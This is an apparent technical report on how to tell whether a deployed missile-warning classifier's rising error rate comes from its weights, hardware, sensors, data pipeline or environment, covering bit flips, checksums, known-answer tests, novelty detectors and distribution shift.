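# Whether a Classifier's Unfitness Lies in the Model, Its Sensors or Its Environment

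## Fitness checks for people and for deployed classifiers

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "missile launch" or "not a launch". Its operators approve it based on tests, then rely on it to make errors no more often than it did in those tests. Sometimes its error rate rises. A satellite's sensor may have aged, a change in the software upstream may have altered the data, or the satellite may be pointing at something unlike anything in the training set. The model may also have had a fault from the start that no earlier input exposed. These causes can look alike to an operator, but they need different repairs. Retraining the model, for example, does not fix a fogged lens. Engineers call finding which component has failed "fault isolation", as distinct from detecting that something has failed.

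Missile warning is a natural setting for this problem because a wrong label can reach people who decide about nuclear weapons, and because nuclear forces already formally check the reliability of their own staff. But little about missile-warning classifiers is public, so most of the experimental evidence comes from aviation, robotics, computer vision and commercial machine learning.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

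The United States screens the people who handle its nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended May 2022) sets the rules for military, civilian and contractor staff in designated positions that involve nuclear weapons, their command-and-control systems, or special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium).

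The department sorts these positions into two grades. A position is "critical" if its holder has access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to tamper with it unnoticed, can directly or indirectly cause a launch, or controls such things as authentication codes. It is "controlled" if its holder has access without that knowledge, guards the weapons, or controls entry to the areas that contain them. Missile crews and the pilots of nuclear-armed aircraft hold critical positions, and most guards hold controlled ones. Clerks and cooks without access fall outside the program.

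The department's table of typical positions does not name the crews who watch for incoming missiles, though some of them might fall under a broad entry for staff who could harm the performance of near-single-point-failure elements of nuclear command and control. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) extends the program to the Space Force, which runs the warning satellites, but only to members who possess nuclear weapons or command-and-control equipment. The program is therefore useful as a worked example of a fitness check, but it can't be assumed to cover everyone in missile warning.

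Before a person starts work, a certifying official (a military officer or civilian with enough personal contact to judge subordinates) decides whether they are reliable. The official needs a favorable background investigation, normally one closed within the past five years, at Top Secret level for a critical position and Secret for a controlled one. Medical staff review the candidate's health records, and the official reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. The candidate also takes drug tests and must show the potential to do the job proficiently. The criteria include dependability, mental alertness, emotional stability and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". If the investigation is still open, the official can grant interim certification, but two people with interim status may not form a two-person team.

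To stay certified, a person must then pass what the department calls continuing evaluation, which covers performance on duty, behavior on and off duty, and general reliability. Certifying officials must observe their people on a "frequent and consistent basis". Colleagues and the person concerned must report anything that might affect reliability. Medical staff alert the official when treatment, medication or short-term stress may impair someone's work. Everyone certified has a new background investigation every five years, and the Department of the Air Force also drug-tests certified military members every calendar year. An official who has been unable to observe someone for a while must fill the gap, for instance with an extra interview, a look at medical records or a credit check.

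The program has several grades of removal:

- Suspension takes a certified person off nuclear duties without starting decertification. Only the certifying official can decide on it. It lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a year.
- Decertification revokes the certification of someone who no longer meets the standards. The certifying official makes the determination and gives written reasons within 15 working days, and a reviewing official at a higher level has to approve it. It goes on the person's permanent record.
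- Disqualification denies eligibility to a candidate who has not yet been certified.

A decertified person can seek reinstatement, and a disqualified person can seek requalification, if the original reason no longer exists. The head of the relevant military department or agency must approve, and the person must repeat the initial screening. A person can be suspended before anyone has determined what is wrong. For example, suspected suicidal behavior takes a person off duty pending a mental health assessment.

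The officials look for a change or defect in the person. The department gives them nine suitability factors: personal conduct, emotional and mental disorders, finances, criminal conduct, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of information technology. Outside events matter through their effect on the person. A death in the family or a divorce may explain a period of instability, which stops counting against the person once both the situation and the instability have passed. None of the nine factors concerns the condition of the equipment. An officer who misjudges a warning because the display is faulty has no reliability defect in the program's sense, and someone else has to find the fault under a different procedure.

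Yearly fitness reviews make sense for people, who can fall ill, start drinking or run into debt between reviews, but none of these things happens to a deployed neural network.

### What stays fixed when a classifier is in use

A neural network classifier is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Write $f_w(x)$ for the score it computes from an input $x$ when its weights are $w$. To train it, developers collect examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with their correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. A training program runs the examples through the function, compares the scores with the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over, looking for weights that make the average penalty

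$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

small, where $\ell$ is larger the further a score lies from the correct label. Then the developers stop, and store the weights.

In use, the function computes a score for each input, and the system reports "launch" if the score exceeds some threshold. This computation doesn't change the weights $w$, so unless the computer itself is faulty, the same input will get the same score next year as it got today. The weights change only when someone retrains the model and installs the result, which then counts as a new classifier for purposes of approval.

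What the classifier receives, however, is a set of numbers that has already come some way from the world. That path is the measurement chain, and a satellite image shows its links:

1. From scene to sensor. The scene is whatever is physically in front of the sensor, including weather and light. Say a rocket is climbing through broken cloud, its exhaust bright in the infrared, with sunlit cloud tops nearby that are bright as well. The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main US constellation for this work, has both scanning and staring infrared sensors, according to Lockheed Martin's *Space-Based Missile Warning, Tracking & Defense*. The sensor turns the incoming radiation into a grid of numbers.
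2. From sensor to data pipeline. The satellite transmits those numbers to a ground station, where software corrects the image, picks out bright spots, and links spots in successive frames into a track.
3. From pipeline to the model's input. The software passes on a patch of the image, or a short list of figures about the track such as speed and altitude. The classifier turns these into "launch" or "not a launch".

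In symbols, if $z$ is the scene, $S$ the sensor and $P$ the pipeline, then $x = P(S(z))$ and the score is $f_w(P(S(z)))$. With $w$ fixed, a classifier whose outputs drift from one month to the next must be receiving different inputs, so something has changed in $z$, $S$ or $P$. (It doesn't follow that the model is blameless. A better model might have coped with the change.)

In the American system, both $S$ and $P$ have been changing considerably. The Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the older Defense Support Program and is preparing to field a new warning architecture (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The last SBIRS satellite entered operation in March 2023 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Space-Based Infrared System*). On the ground, Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, announced in 2025 that modern mobile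 stations were replacing systems from the 1960s. In September 2025, a squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado accepted new processing software called FORGE, which Space Operations Command expects to support both SBIRS and its successors. A classifier trained on data from one set of satellites and one version of the processing could soon be receiving data from another.

### Machine learning in present missile-warning systems

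*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and reliant on human operators to interpret incoming information. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of the automated part is machine learning.

The best-documented case is a Northrop Grumman project called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) gives the Space Force's account of it. Personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The algorithms analyze dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, they cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real event.

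That last result is less informative than it sounds, because the Space Force did not publish how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If real and false tracks appeared in their everyday proportion, only about 83 were real, and a classifier that misses 3% of launches would still catch all 83 about one time in twelve. If the developers added archived launches to the set, which seems likely enough, the evidence is much better. The reported reduction in false tracks also varies by source, and is 70% rather than 80% on Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page. At the Space Force's ratio of false to real tracks, operators would be left with 240 false tracks per real one after an 80% reduction, or 360 after a 70% reduction.

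It is also unclear what the software does with a track that it scores as false. Sodders described a reduction in the false events that reach operators, which implies a filter. But John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would still show a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide what to do with it. The difference matters a lot for fitness, because an operator can catch a wrong label on a visible track but not a launch that a filter has already removed.

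It is unconfirmed whether the Space Force ever received the software. Operational acceptance was planned by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025, and Reim also reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use would start in 2025. No public announcement that this happened is known. Northrop Grumman's undated page calls the project a "concept", and in November 2026 Agahi mentioned it only as something in development in 2024. This does not show that the project failed. The Space Force may have fielded the software without announcing it, or the move to FORGE may have superseded it.

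FORGE is the other system that may use machine learning in operation. Its developer, SciTec (2025), claimed that the version accepted in September 2025 has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and detects more and stealthier threats sooner. Space Systems Command and Space Operations Command announced the same delivery and mentioned better accuracy and more automation, but not machine learning. SciTec's claim to use machine learning is probably true, but we can't tell from its press release which steps use a trained model, or whether any of those models decides between "launch" and "not a launch".

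In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, invited proposals for AI tools that fuse satellite, radar and intelligence data on space and missile threats. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reported that the unit wants results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The request, the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, also calls for confidence scores and a record of where the data came from. It allows both fully automated workflows and workflows with an analyst in charge. The request has not yet led to a fielded system.

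### Unfitness, and a proposed check for it

A classifier is unfit when its error rate under present conditions exceeds the rate for which its operators approved it. If $\hat{y}$ is the label it gives and $y$ the true one, it is unfit at time $t$ when

$$\Pr\nolimits_t(\hat{y} \neq y) > e_0,$$

where $e_0$ is the approved rate and the probability runs over the inputs that are arriving at that time. In missile warning a single overall rate would be a bad yardstick. With 1,200 false tracks to each real one, a classifier that labeled everything "not a launch" would be wrong on fewer than one track in a thousand, and useless. A sensible approval would therefore set separate ceilings for missed launches and for false alarms, and the classifier would be unfit if it broke either.

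Unlike the personnel program, this definition does not specify the cause of unfitness. A network with excellent weights is unfit if its sensor is damaged. It may also be unfit if its sensor is improved, because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, as Stengel told C4ISRNET. He also said that when other countries introduce new weapons, his company has to add them to the training data. Until it does, the error rate may rise even though the satellite, ground station and weights have not changed.

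Operators also can't observe the error rate directly. The Space Force's figures imply about five real launches a month. If a classifier approved to miss 1% of launches came to miss 10%, the chance of even one miss in a month would be about 41%, and someone would still have to notice it. Because counting errors reveals unfitness slowly, a check that needs only the inputs, with no true labels, is attractive.

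One such check is the input-novelty detector, which much of the technical literature calls an out-of-distribution detector. It uses one of several statistical methods to score how much an input differs from the training data, and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. The proposal is to treat these flags as a sign that the classifier may no longer be fit for duty, somewhat as a certifying official treats a change in a subordinate's behavior. Agahi made a similar suggestion, that AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings and so reveal when a warning comes from a faulty sensor rather than a real threat.

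This report examines the comparison with personnel checks as an analogy. The Department of Defense wrote its rules for people, and no military or regulatory body is known to have adopted a novelty detector as the counterpart of continuing evaluation. A certifying official observes the person whose fitness is in doubt, whereas a novelty detector scores the data that comes out of the measurement chain.

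## How a model with fixed weights can still be at fault

The fixed weights described in the previous section give a short argument for watching a classifier's inputs rather than the classifier itself:

1. The weights do not change while the classifier is in use.
2. The same weights give the same output for the same input.
3. So if a classifier that was fit becomes unfit, the cause must lie in the inputs.

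This argument is mostly right, and it is why input monitoring is worthwhile. But both premises have exceptions, some of which engineers have measured. Even where the premises hold, it is easy to read too much into the conclusion, because a change in the inputs can expose a fault the model already had.

"The inputs" also has to mean the inputs together with their true labels. Suppose a country deploys a rocket whose track looks exactly like a common type of false alarm. The classifier receives the same sort of numbers as before, but more of them now come from launches, so its error rate rises.

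### Weights that change after all

A computer typically stores each weight as 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and 23 for the fraction, which sets its exact value. Radiation can flip one of these bits in memory, and the weight then stays wrong for every later input until someone reloads it.

The harm depends heavily on which bit flips. Flipping the top exponent bit can turn a weight of 0.002 into about $6.8\times10^{35}$, while flipping a fraction bit usually makes no visible difference. In *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) flipped bits in trained image classifiers one at a time and measured accuracy after each flip. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, 10,544 of the 21,840 weights (48%) had at least one bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more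 than a tenth. In ResNet18, a larger and widely used image classifier, the share was 40%. The worst single flips reduced accuracy by up to 99%.

These numbers are alarming, but they describe the worst bit in each weight, and radiation doesn't pick the worst bit. If each vulnerable weight in the small network has just one dangerous bit out of 32, a random flip does this much damage about 1.5% of the time. (Some weights presumably have several dangerous bits, so the true figure is higher.)

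Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, found a similar split between harmless and harmful bits in 16 models, including language and speech models. Working mostly with intermediate results rather than weights, they flipped one chosen bit position in every number of a block of data at once. Even so, flipping any one of the 15 lowest fraction bits of 32-bit numbers worsened performance by less than 1%, whereas flipping exponent bits made it collapse. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, showed that flipping the same bit position can be harmless for one stored value and ruinous for another.

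*Safe-NEureka* (2026) gives a rate of about $4.66\times10^{-9}$ flips per bit per day for one commercial memory chip in geostationary orbit at solar minimum. A network with 25 million 32-bit weights, about the size of the image classifier ResNet-50, takes up 800 million bits, so it would have three to four flips a day in such memory. If 40% of its weights have one dangerous bit each, a serious error would occur about every three weeks. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) uses a rate about 200 times higher for low Earth orbit, though for a different chip.

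That estimate assumes 32-bit weights and no error correction, and engineers can avoid both. The standard error-correcting code adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data and can repair any single flipped bit among them. Developers can also store weights as small integers, which have no exponent to flip. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* estimates that accumulated flips in low Earth orbit would take 1.7 years in one case and six years in another to raise a network's error by 5%. Memory errors matter most for a classifier that the satellite carries. The missile-warning software that public accounts describe runs on the ground, where errors from radiation are comparatively rare.

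On the ground, a faulty processor may be the bigger worry. Hardware sometimes produces a wrong result without logging an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, put the share of affected devices in large data centers at roughly one in a thousand, and the usual explanation is a manufacturing defect. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports of such errors from Meta, Google and Alibaba, in AI accelerators as well as ordinary processors. A defective processor can corrupt the weights as it loads or converts them. It can also make arithmetic errors while the weights stay intact, so that the same weights and the same input no longer give the same output.

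Vavelidou and colleagues confirmed on defective servers from Google's fleet that one instruction with identical inputs can give different results, depending on what else the processor has been doing. Faults may also come and go with temperature, workload or power supply, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). This variation makes them easy to mistake for a problem in the environment. If a classifier makes more errors on hot afternoons, the cause might be haze in the scene or a hot processor.

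Experiments that flip one bit at a time probably understate the variety of real faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated graphics processors and found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors. Someone with the right access could also deliberately change stored weights in ways that do far more harm than random changes.

People also change models intentionally. A software update may replace the weights, and an installer may load an old version or the wrong file by mistake. Some systems keep learning while in use, so the fixed-weights argument does not apply to them. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, describes systems that recalibrate themselves to allow for drifting sensors and equipment, and recommends comparing every adjustment with the system's initial operation.

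When a model's weights change, it can be difficult to tell a good adjustment from damage. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), researchers put a chip running a small neural network in a neutron beam and counted 492 changed bits in the memory that held its weights. They switched learning off for this count because they might otherwise have mistaken newly learned weights for radiation damage.

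### The same weights, a different answer

Even if the weights are intact and the processor works correctly, the label for a given input can change, because the weights are only part of what turns an input into a label.

One reason a model with fixed weights can still be at fault is that computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because $10^8 + 1$ rounds back to $10^8$, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. A new chip or a new version of a math library may add the same numbers in a different order, and moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers makes the rounding coarser.

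The resulting differences in score are normally tiny and change a label only if the score was already close to the threshold. Mubarik and colleagues found that flips in low fraction bits were tolerated, which suggests that average accuracy would hardly change. But average accuracy is a poor guide when real launches are so rare. A change that altered one label in a thousand would affect six or seven of the roughly 6,500 potential missile events in a month, which would matter a great deal if one of them was a launch.

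Moving the threshold can have a much larger effect. Suppose the system reports "launch" for any score above 0.5, and a faint launch scores 0.62. If operators raise the threshold to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, the system misses that launch, even though the weights, input and score are unchanged.

The argument still holds under a wider definition of "the model" that includes the weights, the hardware and software that run them, and the threshold. If someone has verified that none of these has changed, a rise in the error rate must come from the inputs.

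### Latent defects

A model with fixed weights can still have a latent defect, a fault that has been present since training and shows only when certain inputs arrive. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the standard definitions, in which a failure is a departure from specified or expected behavior and a fault is its cause. The fault may be a broken component or a mistake in the design or implementation, and such a mistake can be in a system for years before it leads to a failure.

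Suppose the people who labeled the training tracks mistook a rare type of short-burning rocket for a false alarm. The network learns to score such tracks as "not a launch", and nobody notices until a country fires one of these rockets. The model has been wrong about this rocket since it was trained, even though its weights are exactly the approved weights and the processor, sensor and pipeline all work perfectly. An input-novelty detector would probably give the track a low score, because the training data contained tracks just like it.

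In other cases, a new kind of input exposes the defect. If every launch in the training data took place under a clear sky, the network may have learned to rely on a dark background, and the first launch over bright cloud will expose this reliance. The failure then results from both new conditions in the environment and a defect already in the model.

Testing before approval can easily miss a defect like the mislabeled rocket. If one launch in 200 is of the affected type, a test set of 100 launches has a 61% chance of containing none, and a test set of 500 still has an 8% chance. If the larger set contained one, the classifier would miss one launch in 500, well within an approved miss rate of 1%. In service, with about five real launches a month, the first such rocket would appear after more than three years on average.

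Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that testing alone can't justify very high confidence. For the most critical computer-controlled systems, engineers aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, and they rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works to show that they have met that target. Bloomfield and Rushby think such an understanding is infeasible for machine learning at present, because developers arrive at a network's behavior by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. If they are right, operators should assume that any deployed network has undiscovered defects.

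There is a fairly direct way to tell whether a model has changed or was never adequate for the task. An investigator can take the inputs that the running classifier got wrong and run them through a copy of the approved classifier on sound hardware. If the copy gets them right, the running classifier has changed or its hardware is faulty. If the copy makes the same mistakes, either the model was never adequate for these inputs or something corrupted them before they reached the classifier. Restoring the approved weights repairs a classifier whose weights were damaged, but it doesn't help if the model was inadequate.

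Whether an inadequate model is defective depends on the conditions the operators approved it for. A model that fails over bright cloud is defective if they approved it for launches in any weather. If they approved it only for clear skies, the mistake was relying on it in cloud. Without a written range of approved conditions, there is no way to settle whether the fault lies in the model or in how it was used.

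### Fitness as a state or a relation

Under the definition in the previous section, unfitness is a relation between the model and its conditions, whereas the Personnel Reliability Program treats reliability as a quality of the person. The same weights can have a miss rate of 1% on data from one satellite and 10% on data from another at the same moment. If the approved rate is 2%, the classifier is fit for the first satellite and unfit for the second, and it has no fitness independent of its conditions.

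Engineers have reached similar views by different arguments. Valiaveedu argues that assessors must evaluate the data and the model as one unit. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail because components that each work as specified interact in unexpected ways. Their examples include the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A system that combines a sharper sensor with an unchanged classifier could fail in this way.

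One objection is that a relation is awkward to repair, since "unfit" seems to describe the model even when the problem is a fogged lens.

American nuclear power plants deal with a similar awkwardness through the notion of operability. Under their technical specifications, a component is operable only if it can perform its safety function and the power, cooling, instruments and other equipment it needs can also do their part. An emergency pump in perfect condition is inoperable while its cooling water is off. Nobody has to conclude that the pump is broken, only that the plant can't count on it, and the repair crew goes to the cooling water. (Valiaveedu uses "operability" in a different sense, for a deterministic check that a system meets set requirements.)

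By the same rule, a classifier would be inoperable whenever its sensor $S$ or pipeline $P$ failed, whatever the condition of its weights. The rule would not cover the scene $z$, because the scene isn't a supporting system that someone can repair. Operators can't fix the weather or control which rocket another country chooses. Unfitness, however, can arise from the sensor, the pipeline or the scene.

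Whether the model is still the one the operators approved, and still computes what it did when they approved it, depends on the model alone. Operators can check this state without knowing anything about present conditions.

### Checksums and known-answer tests

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from all the stored weights. The operators record it when the model is approved and recompute it later. If the checksum is well designed, an accidental change to any weight will almost certainly change the number, so comparing the two values detects flipped bits, wrong files and unrecorded learning.

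Pranto and colleagues tested RADAR, a checksum scheme that stores a separate signature for each group of weights and compares them while the network runs. On a ResNet18, flipping 15 bits cut accuracy from 69% to 0.2%, and RADAR's recovery step brought it back to 60%. The signatures took up only 5.6 kilobytes.

However, a checksum covers only the data used to compute it. If the program reads the weights from disk, it will miss a flipped bit in the working memory that the processor uses. A checksum on the weights also misses a defective processor, a new library or a changed threshold.

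In a known-answer test, the operators feed the classifier stored inputs and compare its outputs with stored correct outputs. If they compare the final labels as well as the scores, a single test covers the weights, processor, library, precision and threshold. They have to decide how closely the scores must match, since an exact match may fail after a harmless library update and a loose tolerance may miss a small fault.

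The bigger weakness is coverage, because a fault shows only if the stored inputs bring it out. Data-center operators test processors in a similar way, comparing a computation's result with one from a machine presumed healthy. The results of Vavelidou and colleagues are discouraging for short tests of this kind. Only one of the defective servers they analyzed produced errors in tests of a single instruction, and the rest needed longer sequences, up to whole programs. Their own checks, which mostly repeat instructions within a program and compare the results, found 39% more defective servers than checks on the final outputs of the same programs. These were general-purpose processors, not neural-network hardware, but it would still be prudent to run known-answer tests often, and on the operational machine under its normal load.

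Neither a checksum nor a known-answer test finds a latent defect, meaning one the model already had when it was approved. The checksum only confirms that the weights are the approved ones. If the known-answer test uses outputs recorded from the approved model as its correct answers, a defective model will reproduce its own mistakes and pass. If it uses true labels, the test can reveal a defect, but only on the stored inputs, and the approved model would already have failed on those when the operators set up the test.

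### Why an input-only detector misses altered weights

A novelty detector that uses only the inputs can't detect altered weights either. Its score $s(x)$ depends on the input $x$ and not on the classifier's weights. If those weights change from $w$ to $w'$, the classifier's score changes from $f_w(x)$ to $f_{w'}(x)$, but $s(x)$ stays the same. A damaged classifier could therefore mislabel many ordinary tracks without the detector flagging any of them as novel.

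Monitors that check the classifier's outputs do better at this. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) trained a small second network on the full set of scores that an image classifier gives to its classes. The method relies on these scores normally forming a pattern. When their example classifier correctly labeled a handwritten digit as 7, it usually gave its lowest score to 6. After they flipped a bit in one weight, it mislabeled a 5 as 7 and gave 6 one of its higher scores.

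Across five classifiers, the monitor caught 91% to 95% of the misclassifications caused by single-bit weight errors, and wrongly flagged 3% to 12% of correct classifications. At 6,500 events a month, those false-alarm rates would mean roughly 170 to 780 false alarms. In service, the weights would be intact nearly all the time, so nearly all the alarms would be caused by something other than weight errors.

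Cano-Páez and colleagues advise reloading the weights after an alarm and running the input again. If the label changes, the stored weights were probably at fault. Otherwise, operators can look for another cause. But they built their data only from images that the undamaged classifier labeled correctly, so it's unclear how often a novel scene or a failing sensor would also set off the alarm.

Many novelty detectors are neural networks with their own weights in memory. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) reports that when bits were flipped in a network that detects anomalies in satellites, flips in the exponent harmed performance most. A sudden change in the number of flags may therefore come from the detector even when the classifier, sensor and scene have not changed, so the detector needs its own checksum and known-answer tests.

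## Sensor degradation, pipeline corruption and environmental novelty

If the weights, hardware, software and threshold are still the approved ones, a rise in the error rate must come from the scene, the sensor or the pipeline. Four quantities are enough to define these causes:

- $S$ is the scene in front of the sensor.
- $Y$ is the true class of that scene.
- $R$ is the signal that the sensor produces.
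- $X^*$ is the input that reaches the model. The star is a reminder that this is only a record of the world, and may be wrong.

(The letters now stand for what passes along the measurement chain and not for the devices, so $S$ replaces the earlier $z$ and no longer means the sensor.)

Sensors are noisy, so the same scene gives slightly different signals on different occasions. The notation $P(R\mid S)$ means the probability of each possible signal, given the scene. If the sensor responds only to the scene and the pipeline only to the signal, the probability of everything in the chain is a product of three factors:

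$$P(S,Y,R,X^*) = P(S,Y)\,P(R\mid S)\,P(X^*\mid R).$$

Environmental novelty changes $P(S,Y)$, which describes how often each kind of scene turns up and which class it belongs to. Sensor degradation changes $P(R\mid S)$, which describes how the sensor responds to a scene. Pipeline corruption changes $P(X^*\mid R)$, which describes what the pipeline does with the sensor's signal.

A classifier's error rate depends on how inputs and true classes occur together, which is

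$$P(X^*,Y)=\sum_{s,r} P(s,Y)\,P(r\mid s)\,P(X^*\mid r).$$

So if the model, its hardware and its threshold are fixed, the error rate can change only if at least one of the three factors changes.

The closest precedent is in medical imaging. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) treats each scan as an effect of the patient's unobserved anatomy, and defines "acquisition shift" as a change in how anatomy turns into an image. Medical researchers use this term for hardware and software together. *RadEdit* (2023), for example, includes the scanner's manufacturer, hardware and software as well as the imaging protocol. Grouping them may suit a hospital that buys them as a unit, but in missile warning the sensor is in orbit and much of the software is on the ground, so it makes sense to separate them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest,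 Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the world from the pipeline that records it, but its model doesn't include a sensor. The three factors above combine these two approaches.

### What can go wrong at each link

Environmental novelty includes new weather, new backgrounds such as sea ice, new objects such as a recently developed rocket, and familiar objects seen from a new angle. All of these change $P(S,Y)$, but it can also change without novelty, for instance if a country launches twice as many rockets of a familiar type.

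An infrared detector is a grid of small elements that each convert incoming radiation into a number. An element that receives brightness $b$ outputs approximately $r = gb + o$, where $g$ is its gain and $o$ its offset. Suppose a healthy element has $g=1$ and $o=0$, and a launch has brightness 100. A dead element has $g=0$, so its output is the same with or without the launch. If an element's offset drifts up to 20, a faint spot appears where there is nothing. A contaminating film on the optics that absorbs 30% of the infrared dims the launch to 70. Ground software can correct for gain and offset using stored values, but calibration is lost when those values no longer match the detector.

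Sensor degradation is similar to what metrologists, who study measurement, call instrumental drift. JCGM's *instrumental drift* entry in the international vocabulary of metrology defines it as a gradual change in readings due to changes in the instrument itself, rather than in the thing measured or any recognized outside influence on the measurement. The CEOS satellite glossary gives the same definition in its entry *Instrumental drift*. Sensor degradation is slightly broader, because a detector element can also fail suddenly.

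Pipeline faults are more varied, and Leest and colleagues sort them into missing, stale and inconsistent data. Data often goes missing through a failed join, when the software looks for matching records in two tables and finds none. It then fills the gap with zero or a typical value, so the model receives a wrong number that looks ordinary. Data goes stale when an update fails and the software keeps serving old values. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds parsing errors, where software misreads raw logs and undercounts events.

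A misalignment in time would be especially harmful in missile warning. If frames are 5 seconds apart and the software records them as 10 seconds apart, every track appears to move at half its true speed. Preprocessing can also differ between training and use. If the developers scaled pixel values from 0 to 1 and the operational software passes on values from 0 to 255, the classifier will compute scores from inputs on a different scale from its training data.

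Only some kinds of mislabeled data are pipeline corruption. A wrong tag on live data, such as the wrong satellite or time, corrupts the model's input. A wrong true class in the training set creates a latent defect in the model. If analysts record the wrong true class for an event after the fact, the classifier performs as before, but their estimate of its error rate will be wrong.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

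Machine-learning researchers more often classify changes by comparing the statistics of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in training with those in use. Any difference is a distribution shift, also called a dataset shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that authors used the same names for different things, and proposed standard definitions. In their most common form, these are:

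- Covariate shift: $P(x)$ changes, but $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The mix of inputs differs, but any given input still means what it used to.
- Label shift, which they call prior probability shift: $P(y)$ changes, but $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. The classes occur at new rates, but each class looks the same as before.
- Concept shift: $P(y\mid x)$ changes, but $P(x)$ stays the same. The inputs look the same as before, but they mean something different.

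Terminology varies between papers. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also allow a second form of concept shift, in which $P(x\mid y)$ changes and $P(y)$ does not. *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders* (Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition. Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict covariate shift to problems where the input determines the class, as when a customer's behavior determines whether there is fraud. In medical diagnosis, the class determines the input, because the disease causes the symptoms. Missile warning resembles diagnosis because a launch causes the bright spot, so it has no covariate shift under the strict definition. Many authors drop this restriction, which makes it easier to compare the shifts with the three causes.

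Pure label shift changes how common each class is but not what each class looks like, so the classifier still misses the same share of launches and raises false alarms on the same share of false tracks. If the operators set separate ceilings for these two rates, pure label shift can't make the classifier unfit. It does change how much an alarm should worry them. Suppose a certain kind of track is 600 times as common among launches as among false tracks. With 1,200 false tracks to each launch, such a track has odds of 1 to 2 of being a launch, or a probability of one third. If the launch rate doubles, the probability rises to one half.

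These shifts do not correspond to the three causes, and all nine combinations can occur, at least approximately:

| What changed | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | More wildfires, whose tracks look like nothing else | Twice as many launches of familiar rockets | A new rocket whose tracks look like a common false alarm |
| Sensor | Blur that leaves every object recognizable | A sharper sensor that picks up more false tracks of familiar kinds | A film that dims launches to the brightness of sunlit cloud |
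| Pipeline | Temperatures in Fahrenheit that fall outside the Celsius range used in training | A new filter that discards half of the false tracks at random | A failed join that gives launches a speed of zero, previously typical of false tracks |

It may seem strange that a sensor or pipeline could cause label shift, since neither affects how many rockets a country launches. But they do affect which events become tracks that the classifier has to label. (To fit this into the factorization, let $X^*$ take the value "no track" for events that never reach the model.)

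The film on the optics changes both what a given brightness means and how often each brightness occurs, so both $P(y\mid x)$ and $P(x)$ change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such combinations aside as rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. That seems too pessimistic for sensors. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, discusses changes in measurement as a separate type, "domain shift", and suggests estimating the change by matching the overall distribution of pixel values before and after. This could work for a film that dims everything equally, provided the scenes themselves have stayed much the same.

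The literature regularly groups different causes under covariate shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list blurred cameras, degrading sensor mountings, a mix-up of Celsius and Fahrenheit, and unexpectedly heavy rain or fog as sources of it. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes it to different scanners and to different patient populations. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a change of measurement system as a distinct kind of shift, but also gives different scanners as a common cause of covariate shift.

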